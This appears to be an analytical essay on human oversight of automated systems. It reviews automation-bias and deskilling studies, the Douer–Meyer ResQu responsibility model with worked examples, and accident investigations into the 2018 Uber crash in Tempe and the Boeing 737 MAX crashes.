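A robot that is right 90 percent of the time is right in about 78 percent of disagreements (0.252 ÷ 0.324), so the person should usually give in. With a random robot, the person is right in 72 percent of disagreements and should never give in. The participants received no feedback to help them tell which kind of robot they had. A random robot would disagree with them about six times in twelve rounds and the 90 percent robot about four times, a difference they would hardly notice. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85.

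They were mainly mistaken about the robot, and switching was a sensible enough response to what they believed. A person who knows from good evidence that a machine is better, and chooses to follow it, has made a real decision, but it is a decision about whether to trust the machine. If the person then follows the machine every time, its calculations determine each action, and the person would have little responsibility for any of them under Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility.

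### Resistance, training and better interfaces

Other experiments found much less deference. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the public switched to a wrong answer in an estimated 18.2 percent of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 8.3 percent for cadets. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description hardly affected how often the matched public changed theirs.

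Military training may explain this, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to it. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, which is about what guessing would achieve. The difference remained after the statistical analysis adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably overstates people's resistance, because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a person switched answers. Their total of 1,592 trials for the public is about the number expected if they included every easier round with AI advice, so many of the supposed rejections may be cases where people were already right and kept their answer.

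The evidence that good advice goes unused is clearer in medicine. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an AI model from 2023. Doctors with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with access were clearly deciding for themselves, and real patients would have been better off if the doctors had deferred more. Newer models are much stronger, so ignoring one may now do more harm.

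People may also resist some kinds of advice more than others. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following its advice blindly. But these are the participants' own explanations, and people can be influenced by advice without admitting or realising it.

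Rejecting a machine's judgement can be disastrous outside the laboratory. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own.

The evidence that training helps people use AI advice well is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in AI, but these figures include switches to the correct answer, so a lower number isn't always better. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained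 in AI literacy.

Interface design looks more promising. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can rely on the AI. An interface might show the AI's recommendation only after a delay or on request. Cognitive forcing reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals, but it may not be enough when people are very unsure of themselves. Participants in the missile experiments also had to answer before hearing from the robot, with as much time as they wanted, and most still deferred to it.

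Nearly all these experiments took place on screens, and nothing physical happened when a participant chose wrongly. Holbrook and colleagues used a life-sized robot for half the participants in their first experiment, and it was no more persuasive than a projected one. That is some evidence that a machine's advice has a similar effect when the machine has a body. But the experiment didn't test how people behave when they can feel a vehicle pulling to one side or know that a real missile will launch.

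### Losing the skill to disagree

Overriding a machine requires the ability to do better than it. Bainbridge described how an experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct back and forth. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be no better than a beginner when taking over. The takeover is also likely to come when something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. The operator also needs recent knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this.

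She worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never learn. Some operators evidently shared her concern. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

A recent test involving physical work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps while software marks suspicious areas on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors in Poland performed without the software before and after it came into regular use. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before and 22.4 percent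 after.

This fall is worrying, but comparing two periods cannot show that AI caused it, because the patients or the doctors' workload might also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

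| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. Individually, six doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five found them more often and two stayed about the same.

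The two studies may not conflict. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after they removed the AI. Doctors might search less actively while they are used to getting help and recover once it is gone. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. Their own trial also doesn't rule out a real loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. The evidence so far makes some loss of skill plausible, but it doesn't show how common or lasting that loss is.

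AI assistance doesn't necessarily make the combined result worse. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, also described by Sánchez, readers using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. A hospital could reasonably accept that its readers would lose some of their unassisted skill in exchange for these gains, but it would then be less able to notice when the AI was wrong or to work without it.

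### Choices made before the operator arrives

Suppose software at a large plant gives each of 1,000 pumps a weekly score for its risk of failure. A manager decides that pumps scoring above 80 will go on a list, and 20 do. A supervisor then approves or refuses a shutdown for each. If the manager had chosen 60, the list might have had 150 pumps. The supervisor has full authority over the 20 pumps on the list, but by choosing 80, the manager has already decided that the other 130 will keep running without anyone considering whether to shut them down.

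Quotas can narrow the choice further. If the manager expects the supervisor to carry out at least 95 percent of the recommended shutdowns, the supervisor can refuse only one of the 20. If the plant can afford only ten shutdowns a week, the supervisor has to refuse ten, however well supported the software's recommendations are. Neither limit comes from the software, so automation bias would be the wrong explanation for the result. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior people in an army write official procedures telling soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the error belongs to those senior people.

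Defaults can have fatal results in physical systems. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people on their own side. Automated tracking and identification failed, and the established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made the accidents more likely. The crews were therefore acting partly on habits that their organisation had chosen much earlier.

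Deciding in advance can be better than deciding in the moment. An engineer with a month's data and time to consult colleagues may choose a safer threshold than a tired operator would at three in the morning. Bainbridge herself thought that the response has to be automatic where a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors. She argued that if nobody can make that automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

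A person can be included in an automated process for reasons that don't require them to decide anything. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, such as making an outcome more acceptable, giving somebody responsibility for it or slowing the process down. It also argues that lawmakers often add a person in the hope of combining human and machine strengths, without checking whether the person can contribute any. Bainbridge suggested that if operators only carry out a computer's instructions, the computer could use a more reliable device instead.

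She also saw that companies keep such people because written procedures cannot cover every situation. Companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't apply.

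## How much of the outcome can be traced to the person?

The ResQu model of Douer and Meyer measures an operator's causal responsibility by how hard it is to predict the system's actions from the machine's output alone. The operator's share ranges from 0 percent, when the output determines every action, to 100 percent, when the output does not help predict the actions at all.

### The formula

The model measures unpredictability with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a result before anyone learns it, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because "heads" is nearly always the right guess. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

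H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

Conditional entropy, written H(Z | Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about Z once Y is known. If Z is the action that the system carries out, the operator's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | all automation variables) / H(Z)

The automation variables are the machine's sensor readings, its analysis of them and the action it selects. The bottom of the fraction is the total uncertainty about what the system will do, and the top is the uncertainty that remains after accounting for these variables. Under the model's assumption that nothing else in the system behaves randomly, the remaining uncertainty comes from the person.

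The formula becomes simpler when the person has the last word. The action is then always the person's choice, X. If the machine contributes a single verdict, Y, such as "target" or "not a target", the share is

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

For example, a weapon system might examine 1,000 objects and flag 200 as targets. The operator can reject any of these and can also fire at objects the machine did not flag.

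| Machine's verdict | Operator fires | Operator does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not a target | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 198 | 802 | 1,000 |

The operator fires in 19.8 percent of all cases, so H(X) is about 0.718 bits. When the machine flags an object, the operator fires 95 percent of the time, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. When it doesn't, the operator fires 1 percent of the time, which leaves 0.081 bits. The average, weighted by how often each verdict occurs, is 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.081, or about 0.122 bits. The operator's share is therefore 0.122 / 0.718, or about 17 percent, even though the operator has full power to refuse.

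This figure is based on entropy, which gives rare disagreements more weight than a simple count would. By a simple count, the operator disagreed with the machine in only 18 of every 1,000 cases.

The other 83 percent is the part of the outcome that the machine's verdict predicts, which is a weaker claim than saying that the machine caused it. It is not the machine's share in the sense that the formula defines the operator's share. Applied to the machine, the formula would measure how much uncertainty remains about the action once the operator's choice is known. None ever remains, because the operator makes the final decision, so the machine's share would be zero.

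### A weapon that needs approval

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to an imaginary weapon system that finds objects, classifies them and attacks the ones the operator chooses. Every object is either a real target or a harmless lookalike. The operator and the machine measure different properties of the object, such as how it looks and what it emits, and their errors are unrelated.

The operator and the machine each have a sensitivity, which is the gap, in standard deviations, between their average measurements of targets and of lookalikes. A judge with a sensitivity of 1 who favors neither answer catches 69 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 31 percent of the lookalikes. At a sensitivity of 2.3, the figures are 87 and 13 percent. Each also has a threshold for calling something a target, which depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The operator is perfectly rational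 and knows exactly how good the machine is. In the main example, one object in five is a target, and the operator and machine use the same values for how bad each error is.

On these assumptions, the operator's share depends mostly on the ratio of the two sensitivities. It drops below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and it is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. If the machine is less than a third as sensitive as the operator, the operator is responsible for nearly everything. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are good and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

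Someone could therefore raise the operator's share by supplying a worse machine, which nobody would call an improvement in human control.

The operator's share also rises when the operator weighs errors differently from the way the machine is set to weigh them, so a person can contribute a great deal without seeing anything the machine missed. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, that share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent if their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. The designers may have set the machine to miss as few targets as possible, while the operator cares much more about sparing civilians. The operator then has good reason to refuse many of the machine's targets, even while accepting that it distinguishes targets from lookalikes better than any person could.

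In the model, an operator in the loop and an operator on the loop can also have the same share in the outcome, because both weigh the same information and reach the same choice. They differ only in which choice requires them to press something. Douer and Meyer conclude that the distinction between being in and on the loop matters less than people commonly think, at least when time is ignored.

That conclusion holds only if people behave the same way under both arrangements, and there is evidence that they don't. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, ran a similar detection task with 400 participants. Participants tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only advised them. A version of the model adapted to account for how the machine's role is presented generally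 matched their behavior.

### Ideal, measured and felt responsibility

The shares for the weapon are those of an ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how close real people come to that ideal. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but some good items were as long as some defective ones. A red or green square showed how the machine had classified the item. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. After each item, they learned whether they had been right.

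Half the students had a hard version of the task, which gave them a sensitivity of 1, and half had an easier version, which gave them a sensitivity of 2.3. Each student judged 100 items with a weak machine (sensitivity 1) and 100 with a strong one (sensitivity 2.3). The first 50 items with each machine were mainly for practice. The researchers compared the ideal share with the share they calculated from the students' choices, and with the students' ratings of their contribution from 1 to 7.

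| Student | Machine | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The large discrepancy is in the second row. On the model's assumptions, an ideal inspector with poor eyesight and a strong machine would go against the machine in fewer than 2 cases out of 100. The thresholds the students used imply that they did so in about 10. Student and machine together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so these students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured squares. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability.

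These students relied too little on a good machine even though they had feedback. Participants in the missile experiments by Holbrook and colleagues got no feedback and relied too much on a bad machine. So people don't seem to have a fixed tendency to defer to machines or to resist them.

A second experiment gave 30 other students the hard task and two strong machines with the same sensitivity. One machine's threshold matched the students' view of the costs. The other had a very low threshold, so it caught 99.6 percent of defects but also flagged 65 percent of good items. The model predicted that the student's share would rise from 12 percent with the first machine to 73 percent with the second. The measured share rose from 43 to 85 percent.

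This fits the prediction about differing values, but the students may instead have thought the second machine was bad at the job. Only about half of its red signals were correct, and the students rated its ability at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the first machine. An operator who overrides a machine because of a disagreement about values can get the same score as one who overrides it because they think it is incompetent.

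Across the six combinations of student and machine, the correlation between average measured share and ideal share was 0.98. The model predicts well which arrangements will leave people with more influence, but the shares themselves can still be wrong, as the gap between 12 and 46 percent shows. The students' sense of their own contribution also followed the measured share closely, although it depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had contributed. Most of the students were engineering undergraduates, and they were doing a simple task with little at stake.

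### The cheese factory

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy that stores milk in 30 large containers. When a container is empty, a sensor alerts the control room, and the operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and falsely signals that a container is empty. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk still inside.

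Of about 3,900 alerts a month, 99.975 percent correctly indicate an empty container. Operators help to refill the containers, and they estimated that they could tell from memory whether one was empty about nine times out of ten. Even if an operator thinks a container still has milk in it when the alert goes off, the chance that it is empty is 99.775 percent.

The operator can flush the container straight away or spend 15 minutes climbing up to look inside. Flushing a container with milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary inspection costs 750. When the operator has doubts, the expected cost of flushing is about 11 shekels (0.00225 × 5,040), and that of inspecting is about 748 (0.99775 × 750). The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. If the operator follows it, the sensor's signal fully determines what the operator does, so H(X | Y) is zero and so is the operator's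 share.

The researchers then described three incidents to five members of staff. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the incident had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief all held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker took a similar view. All but the production worker were milder in their judgements of the second incident, which cost 2,000 shekels. In the third, the operator doubted an alert and went to check, but the alert was correct. Most of the five approved of the check, but three still held the operator responsible for the delay.

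Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five people's opinions are anecdotal. They compare the results with a general tendency to hold other people more responsible than oneself, and report that the student experiments also showed this tendency. But the paper on those experiments concludes that students rated another person's responsibility much like their own once the researchers put the two ratings on a common scale. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gives better evidence that people prefer to blame the human, since participants did so even when the human and the AI had made the same decision.

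The managers also had a point that the calculation leaves out. In the first incident, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts four hours. The alert was almost certainly false, and the supervisor thought the operator should have called to ask. The model represents the operator's knowledge as a hunch that is right 90 percent of the time, and it includes only two responses, neither of which is calling the supervisor. But calling about every alert would save only about 1.30 shekels per alert on average, so it is hard to fault an operator who had no particular reason for suspicion. The zero describes a sensible policy over thousands of alerts, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have caught this one.

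### Random overrides and useless knowledge

The formula counts any behaviour that the machine's verdict doesn't predict, whether or not there was a reason for it. In the weapon example, a device that held fire on a random 5 percent of flagged objects and fired at a random 1 percent of the others would, on average, produce the same table as the operator and get the same 17 percent. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would get 100 percent without having any meaningful control.

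Douer and Meyer avoid this in the theoretical version of the score by assuming a rational operator, who wouldn't override at random. For measured scores, their partial remedy is to report accuracy as well. In the student experiment, the accuracy figure showed that the weak inspectors' extra 34 percentage points did harm.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, propose a stricter test, under which a person's information has value for a decision only if it changes which action is best. Their measure, boundary regret, is the expected loss from sticking with the machine's choice after learning what the person knows. They prove that its average equals the value of consulting the person.

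In the dairy example, with the costs above, inspecting a container is worthwhile only if the chance that it is empty falls below about 87 percent. An operator's doubt lowers that chance from 99.975 to 99.775 percent. The operator knows something that the sensor doesn't, but far too little to change the decision, so the boundary regret is zero. For a perfectly rational operator, the two measures agree here. They differ when a real operator acts on the doubt, because the operator then has a contribution under ResQu, while the information still has no value under boundary regret.

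Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, which a program and five radiologists had assessed for five conditions. The radiologists clearly had information that was missing from the program's assessments. When misses and false alarms were treated as equally bad, the more a radiologist's opinion improved the prediction, the more useful it tended to be for the decision. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a miss, most of that usefulness disappeared. Among the tenth of cases where radiologist and program disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion would have changed the best action in only about 3 percent. The radiologists knew just as much as before, but whoever decided how bad each error was had determined whether their knowledge affected the decision.

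### When two judges agree

The opposite problem arises when a careful operator agrees with the machine. The operator might carefully examine all 1,000 objects without seeing the machine's verdicts and pick the same 200 targets. The verdicts would then predict the operator's choices perfectly, so the share would be zero, the same as for someone who approved every flag without looking.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, answer that their score measures the person's unique contribution, and that with a score of zero "the same outcomes would be achieved without human involvement". That is true of these 1,000 objects, but if the machine's sensor breaks tomorrow, the careful operator will notice and the other one won't. People often want a human check for failures that haven't happened yet, and a score based on past agreement doesn't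 show whether an operator would catch them. Deliberately changing the machine's verdict and watching what each operator does could distinguish the two.

The choice of which cases to count can be just as misleading. If the weapon's log contained only the 200 flagged objects, the machine's verdict would be "target" every time, so it could not predict which ten the operator refused. The simple formula would then give the operator 100 percent instead of 17. A manufacturer who wanted to show that people were in control could get this figure without falsifying any data, by reporting only the cases that reached the operator. Including more of the machine's variables might lower the figure again. If the ten refused objects were the ten with the machine's lowest confidence scores, those scores would predict every refusal, and the operator's share would return to zero.

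The formula also divides influence between only the operator and the automation. In the second student experiment, whoever set up the machine chose the low threshold, but the model includes the threshold's effects in the automation's share. A low share for the operator therefore doesn't show whether the AI, its designers or a manager had most of the influence.

### Changing conditions and single events

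Calculating a person's share requires knowing how often each combination of the machine's verdict and the person's choice occurs, and those frequencies have to stay stable. They change when an operator is still learning or is tired at the end of a shift. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it settles, and under different assumptions to see how much it changes. They add that exact values often matter less than the ratio between the person's ability and the machine's. This approach is reasonable for comparing designs but less helpful in an emergency, which may end before the share settles.

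The formula doesn't include time, so an operator who had one second gets the same score as one who had ten minutes if they make the same choices. Douer and Meyer listed time as future work in the original paper and again in 2023. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2024) has since extended the model to cases where conditions change during the decision.

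An average share also says little about a single accident. For that, the 2023 paper by Douer and Meyer offers two other measures. One concerns evidence, and compares three estimates of the situation: the estimate from the machine's information alone, the estimate from the operator's own observations alone, and the best combination of the two. The operator's share is

D(combined, machine only) / [D(combined, machine only) + D(combined, operator only)]

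where D is a distance between two estimates, from 0 to 1. In their example, a warning system reports a danger, which on its own would make the danger 72 percent likely. What the operator has seen puts it at 1 percent. The best combination is about 8 percent, much closer to the operator's estimate, so the operator supplied nearly 80 percent of the evidence. If the two sources point to the same estimate, the operator's share is 50 percent. That is a fairer result for the careful operator who agrees with the machine than the zero from the original formula.

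This measure shows how much the operator's evidence should have counted, so an operator who ignored that evidence and obeyed the machine would get the same figure as one who used it.

The other measure rates how reasonable the operator's action was, given what the operator knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and worse ones score less. In the example, the operator dismissed the warning and the danger turned out to be real. Dismissing it still scores 1, because with an 8 percent chance of danger it was the better choice. This measure might have helped the dairy's managers distinguish a bad decision from bad luck.

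An action's score is e^(−d), where e is about 2.718 and d is how much less the action was worth than the best one. The best action therefore scores 1 in any unit of value, but the score of a worse action depends on the unit. An action worth one point less than the best scores 0.37, but it scores 0.00005 if the analyst counts the same values in tenths of a point.

Both measures also need numbers that an investigator may not have. Someone has to estimate how likely the operator was to see what they saw if the danger was real, and how likely if it wasn't. That is possible when the evidence is the length of a rectangle, but much harder when it came from a glance out of a window or a half-remembered conversation.

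## What do vehicle and aircraft investigations show about who decided?

Accident investigators often have a detailed record of the last seconds before something went wrong. Even without exact probabilities, they can use it to work out who had the information, time and power to change the outcome. The cases of an Uber test car, two Boeing airliners and a Waymo robotaxi show how differently information, time and power can be distributed.

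### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise it, sat in the driver's seat and could take over at any moment by braking or steering.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and video of the road and the driver. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

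| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar: a vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Lidar: an unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, not moving | No change |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Car begins slowing slightly for a planned turn |
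| 2.6 | A bicycle, not moving | No change |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Too late to steer around; software holds back braking |
| About 1 | No change | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | No change | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
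| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going. Whenever it changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions. Suppose an object is 3 metres to the left of a car's lane and, a second later, 1.5 metres to the left. The two positions together suggest that it will reach the lane in another second, but the latest position alone could be that of a parked bicycle. The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to watch for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

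By the time the software detected an emergency, it could do little. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, to avoid violent stops for false alarms and to let the driver take over if the danger was real. But the software gave no signal when that second began, so the design relied on the driver having already noticed the danger. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision.

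The pause probably mattered less than the earlier misclassification. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and a rough calculation from those limits suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. That might have improved Herzberg's chance of survival but would not have prevented the collision.

An attentive driver probably could have avoided hitting Herzberg. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with nothing blocking the view. The NTSB estimated that a driver watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond, while Vasquez had one second.

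Investigators inferred from several records that she had been looking at the phone, which the camera inside the car did not show. She told them she was using a tablet on which drivers reported events, but its log had no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The camera showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving.

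The video of the road was more misleading. Herzberg appears on it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But when police drove the same car at the same time of night towards an officer in similar dark clothes, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. That driver was going only 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so the test does not show exactly what Vasquez could have seen. Polk (2019), a prosecutor who reviewed the case, also concluded that the video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended expert analysis.

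Uber had months to prevent the crash. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its braking system active, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber showed that the conflict could be solved by changing its radar frequency and leaving Volvo's system on.

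About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras that could show whether drivers were watching the road, but supervisors rarely checked the video. When they did, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule over about ten months. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's video.

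The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also blamed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The ranking is debatable. In the same report, the NTSB described people as very poor at monitoring automation and Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of complacency, so Uber should have planned for it. But the programme was already playing when the car reached the public road, so this was not the gradual loss of attention that Bainbridge described. Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death, and Uber had made it much more likely that the outcome would depend on her.

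Only Vasquez faced criminal charges over the crash. Polk found no basis for charging Uber. Maricopa County prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the offence as an undesignated felony, while ABC15's *Back-up driver in deadly Uber crash pleads guilty to reduced charge* calls it a minor crime. The descriptions differ because Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left the offence undesignated. Arizona treats such an offence as a misdemeanour for most purposes unless a judge designates it a felony, but as a felony for a few purposes, including probation. Vasquez received three years' supervised probation.

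At the hearing, a defence lawyer argued that Uber, the state government and Herzberg shared responsibility with his client, Vasquez, 12News reported. Some scholars would call Vasquez a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, but she had more opportunity to prevent this failure than the term suggests.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The software involved in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX followed fixed rules written by engineers and contained no AI. Even so, the pilots struggled against a machine whose behaviour they did not understand.

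Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the plane handled with its nose high. A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle at which the plane meets the oncoming air. If that angle was too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

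MCAS used only one of the two vanes on any given flight. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the vane in use on Flight 610 read 21 degrees too high, because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The false reading produced a cycle:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, pushing the nose down.
2. The pilot pressed a switch on the control wheel, which interrupted MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
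3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again, because the vane still gave a high reading.

Pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic stabiliser movement on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. The captain of Flight 610 countered the system more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The plane dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off.

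The pilots could stop MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. Another crew had used them when the same fault occurred on the plane's previous flight, and had landed safely with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But that crew's fault report did not mention the switches, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' training and the explanations in their manuals. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the aviation regulator about MCAS, which helped keep it out of those materials.

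Boeing had assumed that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS to deal with a failure. It expected them to notice the stabiliser moving, recognise a familiar type of fault and use an existing procedure within seconds. American investigators pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without simulating the other alarms that a failed vane sets off. On Flight 610, the captain's control column started shaking at take-off to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. Boeing's assumption might have been reasonable if the moving stabiliser had been the pilots' only problem.

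After that crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines about the repeated nose-down movement and the switches that would stop it. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the plane was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the stabiliser too hard to turn with the manual wheel. The crew apparently restored the electrical power to try the motor, and MCAS activated again and the plane dived. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS, while American and French investigators objected that it included too little about the crew's handling of speed and trim. Both can be true, since the crew might have saved the plane by reducing thrust or correcting the stabiliser for longer, but had only about six minutes to diagnose a situation that Boeing's engineers could have studied for years.

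Boeing's later changes to MCAS show how much of the outcome its engineers had decided in advance. The revised system compares both angle-of-attack vanes and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. It also normally activates only once for each high reading, whereas the original could activate again five seconds after a pilot overrode it.

### Waymo in Austin, 2026

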